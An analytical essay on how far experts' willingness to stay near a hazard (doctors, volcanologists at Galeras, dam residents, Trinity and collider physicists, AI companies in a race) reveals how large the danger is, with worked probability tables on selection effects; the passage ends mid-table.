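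Healio's *Survey* (2011), a report for medical readers, describes the two scenarios. In one, the doctors chose between two operations for colon cancer that each cured 80% of patients without complications. After the first, 16% of patients died within two years and 4% lived with a complication such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. After the second, the other 20% all died. In the other scenario, a new strain of bird flu killed 10% of those who caught it. An experimental treatment halved the death rate from the flu, but it killed 1% of patients and left 4% with some paralysis, mainly in the legs.

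| | Chose the deadlier option for themselves | Recommended it to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer (242 doctors) | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Bird flu (698 doctors) | 62.9% | 48.5% |

Some doctors may have doubted the stated odds, but the survey assigned the roles at random, so each group should have had about the same number of doubters. The gap between the columns therefore comes from how doctors weigh the outcomes. Ubel told Marketplace (2011) that doctors weigh the pros and cons differently when they decide for themselves.

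In both scenarios the options differ for only four patients in every hundred, who die under one and live with a complication or paralysis under the other. A doctor who picks the deadlier option for himself is choosing as if those conditions were worse than death. Some of the doctors may have thought so. In an editorial that Healio quotes, Shaban and colleagues suggest instead that doctors can imagine a patient adapting to a disability, but imagine the suffering when they picture themselves with it.

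Sixty-three percent of doctors would refuse the flu treatment for themselves, even though they had read that the flu killed one patient in ten and that the treatment would cut deaths to 6%. Their refusal reflected how they felt about paralysis. A patient who heard only the 63% figure would probably conclude, wrongly, that the treatment didn't work or that the flu was mild.

The survey is limited because its illnesses were imaginary and fewer than half of the doctors who received each scenario replied. The gap between what doctors choose for themselves and what they recommend also doesn't always run in the same direction. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7% of physicians would have accepted for themselves an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of benefit, while only 3% would have recommended it. So patients can't apply a standard correction to their doctors' advice.

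These results complicate the lesson from the estate agents, whose own sales were a better guide to the market than their clients' sales. An agent and his client both want a high price, so he holds out longer when selling his own house mostly because he knows the market better. Two people facing a serious illness may want quite different things. When they do, a patient learns less about the odds from what a doctor would do for herself than from asking the doctor what the odds are.

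### Volcanologists in the crater

Volcanologists go closer to a known danger than almost any other scientists, and some die there. *Volcanic fatalities database* (Brown, Jenkins and colleagues, 2017) lists deaths at volcanoes since 1500, including those of 67 scientists and people supporting their work, who were killed in 22 incidents. Nearly half of the 67 died in 1952, when an undersea eruption near Japan sank a ship carrying seven scientists and 24 crew. Across all the incidents, 49 people died within a kilometre of the crater. About three-quarters of the deaths came in small eruptions.

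The count shows that the danger is real, but it doesn't give the risk to one scientist, because the database doesn't record safe visits to craters. It includes 16 deaths in the thirty years to 2017. If about 300 people worked regularly near active vents then, their risk was about 1 in 560 a year, close to the ceiling for a worker with a $20,000 premium. If there were 3,000, the risk was a tenth of that. Scientists kept going either way, and it would be hard to tell from their willingness which figure was closer to the truth.

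The deadliest of these incidents on land happened on 14 January 1993 at Galeras, a volcano in Colombia. Baxter and Gresham (1997), in *Deaths and injuries in the eruption of Galeras Volcano, Colombia*, report that the eruption killed six volcanologists and three tourists in the crater. The scientists were attending a United Nations workshop on monitoring the volcano and reducing its dangers. Many of the party were gas specialists who wanted to standardise their sampling methods. One survivor told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that an eruption an hour earlier would have killed everyone, because they had all been in the mouth of the inner crater. Another scientist called it a small eruption.

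A rough calculation shows how an informed person could decide to enter a volcanic crater. Suppose the crater explodes twice a year without usable warning, and each explosion kills half of those inside. A four-hour visit carries a chance of death of about 1 in 2,200. If a life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is about $4,600, which a scientist might well accept for samples that could help to protect a city. Five such visits a year would raise her annual chance of death above 1 in 500.

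It is less clear that the scientists at Galeras judged the risk accurately when they made this trade. Stanley Williams, who led the trip, said later that he had known there was danger, but Time's *The Crater Of Death* adds that the mountain had seemed calm that morning. PBS describes the party as confident that no eruption was imminent. Baxter and Gresham write that the volcano erupted without warning. But the USGS reports that a small ash plume and a series of tremors came first, and that it is unclear why the group went ahead.

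Much of the later argument concerned a type of seismic signal called a tornillo, which had also preceded an explosion at Galeras in July 1992. According to *Rumble from roll of the dice*, a Times Higher Education review of two books about the disaster, one of the books claims that the scientists should have understood the signals. The book cites a paper summary from the workshop itself that compared conditions with those before the 1992 explosion. Williams replied that such accusations are easy to make in hindsight. Most likely, the scientists accepted the general danger of an active volcano but underestimated the danger on that particular day. Their presence in the crater is consistent with either accepting the danger or underestimating it.

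The presence of so many experts at Galeras was also a sign of danger, although people usually take it as a sign of safety. The United Nations project studied dangerous volcanoes, and it included Galeras because 300,000 people lived below it in Pasto. A quiet, harmless volcano would have attracted far fewer volcanologists, so a tourist on the rim would have been mistaken to feel safer because so many had gone in.

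## Who is left to be observed

The tourist on the rim at Galeras could see the volcanologists who had chosen to come, but not any who had stayed away. A visitor to a plant or a laboratory likewise sees only the experts who chose to work there. The neighbour's third premise, that the visible experts are a fair sample of those who know the hazard, can therefore be false even when every expert is honest, competent and free to leave.

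### The people under the dam

In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, the geographer Jared Diamond (2003) described a narrow valley below a high dam. If the dam burst, the flood would drown people for a long way downstream. He said pollsters find that fear of a burst is low far from the dam and rises closer to it. But reported fear falls to zero within the last few miles, where people would be most certain to drown. Diamond attributed this to psychological denial, because he thought nobody could live right under the dam and stay sane without denying that it might burst.

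He repeated the story in his book *Collapse*. Jeff Kaufman read it there and asked in a blog post, *Psychological Denial and Dams* (2011), how we know that the people most worried about the dam hadn't moved away.

A search for the original survey found nothing. In the lecture, which the online magazine Edge published, Diamond credits only "attitude pollsters", and the passage Kaufman quotes from the book adds nothing about the source. Neither gives a place, a date or the number of people questioned. The pattern may be real, but it is safer to treat it as an illustration than as a finding.

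Both explanations predict that people living below a dam will be calm. Diamond's is that residents are afraid at first and grow calm, while Kaufman suspects that the frightened ones move away and nobody's mind changes. A researcher could test this by interviewing residents while a dam is being built and again ten years later, including those who have moved away. She could also interview people who can't afford to move. If they are as calm as their neighbours, departures don't explain the calm. The answer matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the dam is safe, because either process could produce calm residents below a dam that is about to fail.

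### How departures change the count

Suppose 100 experts work near a hazard and 20 of them think it large. Fifteen of those 20 leave, and so do 4 of the other 80, for unrelated reasons. That leaves 5 worried experts and 76 unworried ones. A visitor who polls the remaining 81 finds that about 6% are worried. The figure was 20% before anyone left, and no expert has changed her mind. Among the 19 who left, about 79% are worried.

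| Share of the worried who leave | Worried among those who stay | Worried among those who leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 16% | 56% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 75% | 6% | 79% |
| 95% | 1% | 83% |

Departures alone are unlikely to produce the zero level of worry that Diamond reports. With these numbers, more than 96% of the worried residents would have to leave before worried people made up less than 1% of those remaining. But the table omits people who would never have bought a house under the dam because they feared it.

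The table also shows that two of the neighbour's premises conflict. She needs experts to act on their fears, because otherwise their staying is no evidence about the danger. But the more reliably they do so, the less the remaining experts' opinions represent those of the whole group.

An observer can avoid this difficulty by picking an expert in advance and watching what he does. In the top row of the first section's table, 95% of experts would stay near a small hazard and 5% near a large one, so seeing that expert stay has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of a small hazard. But if 100 experts decide independently, the chance that at least one stays near a large hazard is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A visitor who arrives later would almost certainly meet somebody who stayed, whatever the size of the hazard, so the meeting has a ratio of only about 1.01. The visitor needs to know how many experts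 there were at the start. If 95 of the 100 are still there, the hazard is almost certainly small, and if only 5 are, it is almost certainly large.

The distortion is probably much milder in ordinary workplaces than in the example. The two-year quit rates used earlier for Robinson's workers were 23.4% for the worried and 20% for the others. At those rates, a worried share of 20% would fall only to about 19% after two years. If the same rates held for twenty years, the worried would make up about 14% of the original staff who remained.

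### Belief, taste and survival

Experts may leave a hazard because they think it is large, because they mind the danger more than others do, or because it has already hurt them. Each reason for leaving distorts a different aspect of the evidence from those who stay.

Smoking is a simple example of selection by belief. In *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?*, Viscusi (1990) used a national survey of 3,119 people to test whether beliefs about the risk of lung cancer were related to smoking. People who thought the risk was higher were less likely to smoke, so smokers are disproportionately people who think it is lower. But smokers and non-smokers both greatly overestimated the risk. Selection by belief leaves a group that is less worried than the whole population, but not necessarily less worried than the risk warrants.

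Even when people agree about how dangerous a job is, they may differ in their willingness to take it. In *Worker Sorting and the Risk of Death on the Job*, DeLeire and Levy (2004) used family structure as a rough measure of how willing people were to trade safety for wages. Among both women and men, single parents were the most averse to jobs with a risk of death. A single mother may agree with a childless colleague about a job's danger but turn it down because her children depend on her.

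Hersch and Viscusi (1990), in *Cigarette Smoking, Seatbelt Use, and Differences in Wage-Risk Tradeoffs*, put money values on such differences. They asked workers how risky their jobs were and compared the answers with their pay. On average, workers' wages implied a value of $48,000 for avoiding an injury serious enough to cost a day's work. The figure was $81,000 for non-smokers who wore seat belts. The study found no evidence of a positive value for smokers who did not wear seat belts.

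We can put these figures into the benefit-over-loss bound from the previous section. Suppose a worker gains $1,000 a year by staying in a job that might injure her. If she is average, she will stay as long as she thinks the yearly chance of injury is below 1 in 48. If she is a non-smoker who wears a seat belt, the limit is 1 in 81. If she smokes and doesn't wear one, the estimates imply no limit. An onlooker who assumes that people in a dangerous job mind injury as much as everyone else does will therefore set the upper limit on the chance of injury too low.

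Viscusi and Hersch (2001), in *Cigarette Smokers As Job Risk Takers*, found that smokers chose riskier jobs than non-smokers but received less total pay for the risk. The standard theory of danger money can't easily explain this, because workers who take more risk should be paid more for it. Smokers were also injured more often in jobs that were equally risky on paper, and Viscusi and Hersch argue that the labour market therefore offers them a smaller increase in pay for each increase in risk. So smokers' low pay for danger partly reflects what employers will offer them, and an onlooker can't treat it as a pure measure of how much they mind getting hurt.

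Sorting can also distort the average figure. Researchers who estimate the value of a statistical life see what each worker earns in the job she chose, but not what she would have earned in the job she rejected. Suppose a risky job pays everyone $1,000 more than a safe one but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Ann could earn $60,000 in the safe job or $61,000 in the risky one, and she takes the safe job because she can afford to. Ben could earn $59,300 or $60,300, and he takes the risky job. A researcher who compares their actual wages sees a gap of only $300 and infers that a life is worth $3 million to them, when the $1,000 premium implies $10 million.

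DeLeire, Khan and Timmins (2013), in *Roy Model Sorting and Nonrandom Selection*, used American survey data to correct for sorting of this general kind. Their estimates of the value of a statistical life were three to four times as large as those from the usual method. If a $10 million figure needed the same correction, the ceiling for a worker who earns an extra $20,000 a year would drop from 1 in 500 to between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 2,000. This correction makes her decision to stay more reassuring, but allowing for a taste for risk makes it less reassuring. An onlooker rarely knows enough about one expert to say which correction matters more.

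If people left because of their tastes and held the same beliefs as those who stayed, the stayers' stated odds are still a fair sample of expert opinion, even though their willingness to stay isn't. An onlooker can therefore learn what experts believe by asking the stayers. If people left because they were more worried, asking the stayers doesn't help, because the leavers' higher estimates are missing from the sample.

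Escaping injury can mislead even the workers who stay. Take the worker from an earlier section who thinks it equally likely that her job injures 2% or 20% of its workers a year. Suppose the true rate is 20%, everyone who gets injured leaves, and nobody hears about anyone else's injuries. After five years, about a third of the original workers remain. Each of them has gone five years without an injury, and if she reasons correctly from that record, she will put the chance that the job has the higher injury rate at only 27%. These workers all underestimate the danger, even though they are experienced, sincere and good at probability. They could correct the mistake by finding out what happened to the two-thirds who left.

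Nobody can interview the people a danger has killed. Any thirty-year veteran of a deadly trade can say he has never had a fatal accident, whether the trade kills 1% or 10% of its members each year. Brown and colleagues' database of volcano deaths is therefore a better guide to the danger than the recollections of volcanologists who survived.

### The most optimistic group goes first

Selection can also happen before anyone starts work. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider projects that any one of several groups could start and that would affect everyone. Each group wants to do good and goes ahead only if it thinks the project is worthwhile. But each group's estimate contains some error, so whether the project happens depends on the most optimistic group. This is the unilateralist's curse, which resembles the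 winner's curse at auctions, where the person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

Let *V* be the project's true value, measured in standard deviations of a group's error (roughly the error's typical size). Each group sees *V* plus an independent error drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If the project is harmful and *V* is −1, a group proceeds only when its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five groups, the chance that all hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one proceeds 58% of the time.

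The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of seeing somebody start the project. It compares a project that is beneficial by one standard deviation with one that is harmful by the same amount.

| Groups able to start | Chance that at least one starts the harmful project | Likelihood ratio of seeing it started |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 29% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.2 |
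| 20 | 97% | 1.03 |

The fact that somebody went ahead with a project is fairly good evidence that it is safe when only one group could have done so, but almost no evidence when twenty could have.

None of this requires greed or systematic bias, and the five groups' average estimate may be quite accurate. But a visitor to the project meets only a group that went ahead. On average, such a group thinks the harmful project is worth about +0.5, when its true value is −1, so the visitor will find its members sincerely convinced that they are doing good.

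Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but the population grew and destroyed large areas of farmland. Someone who judged the danger by Austin's confidence would have ignored every landowner who had considered rabbits and decided against them.

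The onlooker can learn a lot from the groups that decline, if he can find them. If he learns that all five groups considered the project and only one went ahead, the project looks almost certainly harmful, even though knowing only that it had started was mildly reassuring. In this model, that pattern is about 149 times as likely if the project is harmful as if it is beneficial. Real groups share information and mistakes, so 149 is too high, but the pattern is still evidence of harm.

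The curse reverses when any one group can block a project. The most pessimistic group then decides, so an onlooker should infer less from the fact that a project did not go ahead.

### Learning from those who hold back

A sensible group can correct for the curse by asking, before it acts, why nobody else has acted, and by estimating the project's value as if the group were the most optimistic of those who considered it. Experienced bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

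Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this requires. They assume that the true values of possible projects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same standard deviation as the errors. Each group should then proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54 when two groups could act, or above 1 when four could. With four groups and a threshold of 1, the chance that somebody starts our harmful project falls from 50% to 9%. This threshold also stops some good projects. One worth +0.5 would go ahead 77% of the time rather than 99%.

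The correction also makes the groups' conduct more informative. Seeing somebody start the project has a likelihood ratio of 2 if none of the four groups makes the correction, and about 11 if all four apply the stricter threshold. An onlooker should therefore find out whether a developer knows who declined to do the same thing, and whether it took their reasons seriously.

To make the correction, a group has to know roughly how many others could have acted, and whether they held back on purpose or never thought of the idea. Sharing evidence would settle this, but groups can't always share it. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) suggests that a group could instead keep its own opinion but defer to others in what it does. It notes that even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias. With five groups, the chance of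 the harmful project going ahead would return to 16%. An onlooker would then have to be careful not to mistake deference for opposition, because a group that deferred might still privately favour the project.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often correct for the curse. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It adds that a race is likely to promote secrecy, which would make it harder for developers to learn from one another's restraint.

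A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their call for conformity. That is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, since the world may have benefited a good deal from people who ignored the majority. But it doesn't justify inferring from the builders' confidence that the danger is small, because the people who act alone will still be the most optimistic, whether or not they are right.

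### Counting everyone who could have been there

To avoid a biased sample, an investigator should decide whom to count before she knows what they went on to do. She might list everyone who qualified in a field in a given year, or everyone a company offered a job, and then find out where they are now. If she instead finds AI researchers through recent conference papers, she will miss those who left the field over its dangers.

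Suppose that the 100 experts in the earlier example came from a pool of 160 qualified people, of whom 60 declined to join. The full count might look like this:

| | Think the hazard large | Think it small | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to join | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Joined and left | 15 | 4 | 79% |
| Joined and stayed | 5 | 76 | 6% |
| Everyone qualified | 60 | 100 | 38% |

Polling only the people who left would be as misleading as polling only those who stayed. People who resign from an AI company with a public warning are also a sample selected by belief, so an investigator should weigh them against everyone else who had the chance to stay.

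She also needs to ask people why they left, because many leave for reasons unrelated to the danger, and a simple count of departures exaggerates the alarm. People who declined to join are harder to use as evidence, because some of them never looked closely at the hazard and they lack whatever the insiders learned on the job. She might reasonably give their opinions less weight, provided she does the same for insiders who have never studied the danger.

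Often she can't find the experts who left, but she can still estimate the make-up of the original group if she knows what share of the worried and of the unworried left. If three-quarters of the worried left, each worried expert who remains represents four, so the 5 who remain imply 20 at the start. If 5% of the unworried left, the 76 who remain imply 80, so 20% of the original group were worried. This estimate is only as accurate as the assumed rates. If she wrongly thought that half of the worried had left, she would estimate 11%.

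Without any such assumption, she can still work out how wrong the visible sample might be. Of the 100 who joined, 5 are known to be worried and 19 are missing. If none of the missing were worried, the original share was 5%, and if all of them were, it was 24%. When she includes the 60 who declined to join, the range widens to between 3% and 53%. If a range that wide would change her decision about the hazard, she should spend her time tracing the missing people, because further interviews with the stayers can't narrow it.

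## Hazards that leaving does not escape

An investigator who traced every missing expert might still learn very little about a shared hazard, because experts who quit lose their salaries and remain in about as much danger as before.

In the benefit-over-loss bound, *p* was the extra chance of harm that a person runs by staying:

*p* = chance of harm if she stays − chance of harm if she leaves

A worker beside a tank that may explode escapes the danger entirely by leaving, so *p*, the amount by which leaving reduces her chance of harm, is the whole hazard. When a hazard is shared, her chance of harm is nearly the same whether she stays or leaves, so *p* is close to zero however large that chance is. A person who thinks only of her own safety and pay will then stay whether she expects a disaster or not.

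### What quitting is worth to one engineer

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the technology she works on will kill everyone. Thousands of other people work on it too, and she thinks her quitting would lower the chance by one in a million, from 20% to 19.9999%. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, that reduction is worth $10 to her. If the job pays $20,000 more than she could earn elsewhere, staying is in her self-interest. The same would be true if she thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.02%. To outweigh the money, quitting would have to lower her own chance of death by 1 in 500, 2,000 times as much as she expects.

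If engineers considered only themselves, the same proportion of them would stay whether the hazard was large or small. The likelihood ratio of staying would be 1, so an onlooker who put the chance of a large hazard at 20% would still put it at 20% after seeing an engineer stay.

Her effect on other people is much larger. Reducing the risk to 8 billion people by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so by keeping the extra $20,000 she gives up those lives for $2.50 each. She could still believe in the 20% and stay. She may doubt that quitting would help, since the company could replace her within a month. She may think she makes the work safer, in which case quitting would lead to more deaths. Or she may care about strangers without letting expected deaths decide her career, just as most people give less to charity than they could afford.

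The one-in-a-million figure is also a product of two beliefs, the size of the hazard and the share of it she could remove. An engineer who puts the hazard at 20% and thinks she could remove 1/200,000 of it has as much reason to quit as one who puts it at 2% and thinks she could remove 1/20,000. Like Ruth and Omar at the chemical plant, they make the same choice for different reasons.

Some people do resign on principle. If a tenth of those who would otherwise stay left because they thought the hazard large, the ratio would be about 1.1, and seeing one engineer stay would lower the onlooker's estimate from 20% to about 18%. That change would reflect the engineers' consciences, because leaving doesn't make them safer. The onlooker would learn more by asking the engineer for her forecast, or by looking at choices that depend on it, such as how much she saves for old age.

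### Two dangers at the Trinity test

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The bomb released about as much energy as 21 kilotons of TNT, according to *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026). Scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it, had considered the danger that the blast could kill anyone too close. Some had also asked whether the heat might set off a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread through the whole atmosphere.

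The nearest observers watched from shelters several miles away. Distance protects people from a blast, so where the scientists stood is good evidence of the largest explosion they thought likely. An onlooker could have estimated its size from their distance alone, because the range at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy. Someone twice as far away can tolerate a bomb eight times as powerful.

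Experts' behaviour can show what they believe about a danger, but that belief may be wrong. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson describes the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954. Scientists predicted a yield of five megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. The explosion trapped some of them in their bunkers. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the area the navy had closed, and one of the crew died.

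The observers' distance at Trinity is not evidence of how likely they thought the bomb was to ignite the atmosphere. Someone who thought ignition had a 10% chance had the same reason to stand in a shelter several miles away as someone who thought it impossible. Attending was not a sign of confidence either, because a scientist who stayed at home in Chicago would have been no safer from a burning atmosphere. James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the test, wrote that the flash lasted so long that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire.

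The evidence against ignition comes from physics. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a report dated August 1946. Air could ignite only if fusing nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot air lost it. The nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and air is too transparent to trap the radiation. Where the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only bombs far larger than those then under consideration could reach such temperatures.

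The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calls this a fairly definitive refutation. The report itself was more cautious, leaving open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. It also came a year after the test, so it may not match the reasoning the scientists relied on in 1945. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, concluded more firmly that no explosion could make the Earth's air or oceans burn in this way.

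The best-known odds are much more doubtful than the physics. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She reported that he had decided to stop if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, and the 1946 report contains no probability. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, about it. Bethe replied, through a colleague, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected the article.

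If Compton did hold this view, his threshold shows how personal and shared risk diverge. At $10 million for a life, avoiding a three in a million chance of death would have been worth $30 to him. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, the same risk meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths. In another story, Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. He was apparently joking, and the bets couldn't have shown whether anyone believed in the second outcome, because nobody could have collected the winnings.

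### Physicists and their own survival

People later asked whether particle accelerators, which smash tiny pieces of matter together at enormous speeds, could destroy the Earth. Physicists live on the Earth too, which is a reason to doubt that they would run a machine that might kill them and their families. Johnson admits in *The Black Hole Case* that it seems absurd, in the abstract, for apparently normal people to risk the planet for an experiment. After looking at how scientists make such decisions, he still considers a disaster unlikely, but plausible enough to give one pause.

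Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, gives an early example from Berkeley in the 1970s, where he was a graduate student. Physicists planning to collide heavy nuclei wondered whether they might create an abnormal form of matter that would swallow the Earth within seconds. A committee met behind closed doors and wrote a one-page report in May 1979, about five years after experiments with lighter nuclei had begun. The laboratory then went ahead with the heavier ones. When Kapusta later asked the director's office for the report, it had no record of one. Someone who judged the danger by the physicists' conduct would not have known how brief the written case was.

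Kapusta also recalls that if the Earth had disappeared, no physicist would have been left to take the blame. This further weakens the appeal to survival. People who could lose their jobs or go to prison after an ordinary accident have a reason for caution beyond their own safety, but that reason is absent if the accident would kill everyone.

The dispute became public in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The main worry was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, put the chance of a rapid catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. A group that Brookhaven consulted derived several limits under different assumptions. It originally said that limits as high as about 1 in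 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent multiplied these limits by the 6 billion people then alive to calculate the expected deaths they allowed. The CERN group's limit still allowed 120, and the Brookhaven group's most cautious limit allowed 60,000, even after the group had refined its calculations and reduced that limit to 1 in 100,000. Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called this multiplication "absurd", but the Brookhaven group withdrew its reassuring descriptions after Kent criticised them.

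Kent also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which rejected any risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Scaled to the death of everyone on Earth, the same standard gives a limit of about one in a million billion per year (10⁻¹⁵). He stressed that the groups' figures were upper limits and that the true risk might be zero. He did not try to assess physicists' separate theoretical reasons for thinking dangerous strangelets impossible.

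A physicist's concern for her own life could not have settled this dispute. Kent compares the risk of 2 in 100 million with an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. At $10 million for a life, even a physicist who could have cancelled the entire experiment would have gained only 20 cents' worth of safety for herself. She could sensibly accept that risk while the public had good reason to refuse it.

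The American judge Richard Posner tried to weigh the collider's risk against its benefits. As recast in Johnson's *The Black Hole Case*, his calculation gave a benefit of $2.1 billion and a cost of $1.7 billion over ten years. Posner assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe each year and valued human extinction at $500 trillion after discounting. The resulting expected loss of $500 million turned a $400 million gain into a $100 million loss. But he had valued each life at only $50,000, because he thought people ask for very little money to accept a tiny risk. Johnson objects that a death is just as bad however unlikely it was. At $5 million a life, the expected loss would be about $30 billion. Johnson also shows that small changes to Posner's other guesses can make the collider look worthwhile, so the total is not much of a guide. Both men's figures depend on what a life is worth when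 the risk is tiny, and we can't learn that from the fact that physicists went to work.

### An argument that does not depend on conduct

The best evidence that colliders are safe comes from cosmic rays, not from how physicists behave. These fast particles from space have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* estimates that they have already produced as many collisions on Earth as about a million experiments at its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). If such collisions were dangerous, they should have destroyed the Earth long ago.

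The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe the outcome if it had been destroyed. This is an extreme form of the selection effect. The survival of the Moon and distant stars is better evidence, since we would still be here to notice if they had disappeared.

Kent shows how far the Moon's survival limits the possible danger from a collider. On the Brookhaven group's most cautious original assumptions, if a collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. But if the collider's chance of destroying the Earth were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving (*e*⁻¹). Its survival therefore rules out a large danger but not one of 1 in 10,000.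 Kent suspects that the group overlooked this when it called its margin comfortable.

Microscopic black holes needed separate treatment because, as APS Physics points out, the simple version of this argument might not cover them. A black hole created by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while a collider could make one slow enough to stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that white dwarfs, extremely dense dead stars, would stop even the fast ones. If the black holes were dangerous, certain white dwarfs that astronomers can see should no longer exist. *The Black Hole Case* notes as a weakness that the argument relied on eight stars, five of them known from a single paper.

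This was the third main argument in ten years against a black hole disaster, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces the changes. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. After new theories suggested that the LHC might, a CERN group said in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate. A pioneer of the theory of evaporation then questioned whether they would. CERN kept building the collider throughout, so someone watching only its conduct would not have known that it had twice needed a new argument.

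Arguments from physics can also be wrong, and an estimate of a very small risk should include that possibility. *The Black Hole Case* describes how Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg include it. They take the chance of disaster if the argument is sound and the chance if it is flawed, multiply each by the probability of that case, and add the results. Suppose an argument gives a 1 in a billion chance of disaster. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the original figure.

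An onlooker can judge the collider's safety much better from the cosmic-ray argument than from the physicists' conduct. Somebody with no stake in the collider can check the argument for mistakes, as the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga did when he disputed the safety case about black holes. The argument also distinguishes a dangerous collider from a safe one, because dense stars would not have survived if cosmic-ray collisions destroyed them. Physicists would have gone to work at either collider if they believed it was safe or thought that quitting would not stop it.

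### When stopping alone changes little

Competition can put companies or countries in the engineer's position. Imagine five companies developing a technology that has a 20% chance of killing everyone if they all continue. If one stops, the others hire its staff and take its customers, and the chance falls only to 19%. Each company's head gains $1 million by continuing and values her own life at $10 million.

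The safety she would gain by stopping alone is worth only $100,000 to her, so she continues. If all five stopped, the chance would fall to zero, which would be worth $2 million to each of them. All five would therefore prefer that everyone stop, but none will stop first.

If the total danger were only 2%, and one company's withdrawal lowered it to 1.9%, the heads would also continue. But they would now reject a general halt, because it would cost each head $1 million and be worth only $200,000 to her. An onlooker who sees all five companies working can't tell which situation they are in. He could learn more from whether each would accept a halt that also bound its rivals. This question matters for AI companies too, because they often cite their rivals when explaining why they keep building.

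A company may also think it is more careful than its rivals, and so believe that withdrawing would raise the danger, say from 20% to 21%. In that case, a leader who worries about the danger has more reason to stay than one who doesn't. The company's decision to continue is then, if anything, weak evidence that the hazard is large.

If a company says it continues only because of its rivals, an onlooker can watch what it does when a rival drops out. Fear of a German bomb was a strong motive for the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the Trinity test. The race with Germany was by then no longer enough to explain the work. This doesn't show that the scientists thought the danger small, because the United States was still at war with Japan.

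### People who could stop it

One objection is that leaders have far more influence than employees. An engineer's decision to stay may reveal almost nothing about the danger, but the head of her company could cancel the project. The table compares what each would achieve by stopping if the total danger is 20%.

| Who stops | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Value to her own safety | Lives saved in expectation |
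|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 1 in a million | $10 | 8,000 |
| The head of one of the five companies | 1 percentage point | $100,000 | 80 million |
| Someone who can stop all five | 20 percentage points | $2 million | 1.6 billion |

The $2 million is only a rough figure for a risk this large, so we can use the corrected version of the bound to find the largest danger a leader would accept. We assume that her reward makes her life a quarter better and is therefore worth $2.5 million to her.

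| What the leader cares about | Largest danger she would accept if she could end it | Largest danger she would accept if four rivals would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Only herself | 20% | 83% |
| Herself, and each stranger's life at $1 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

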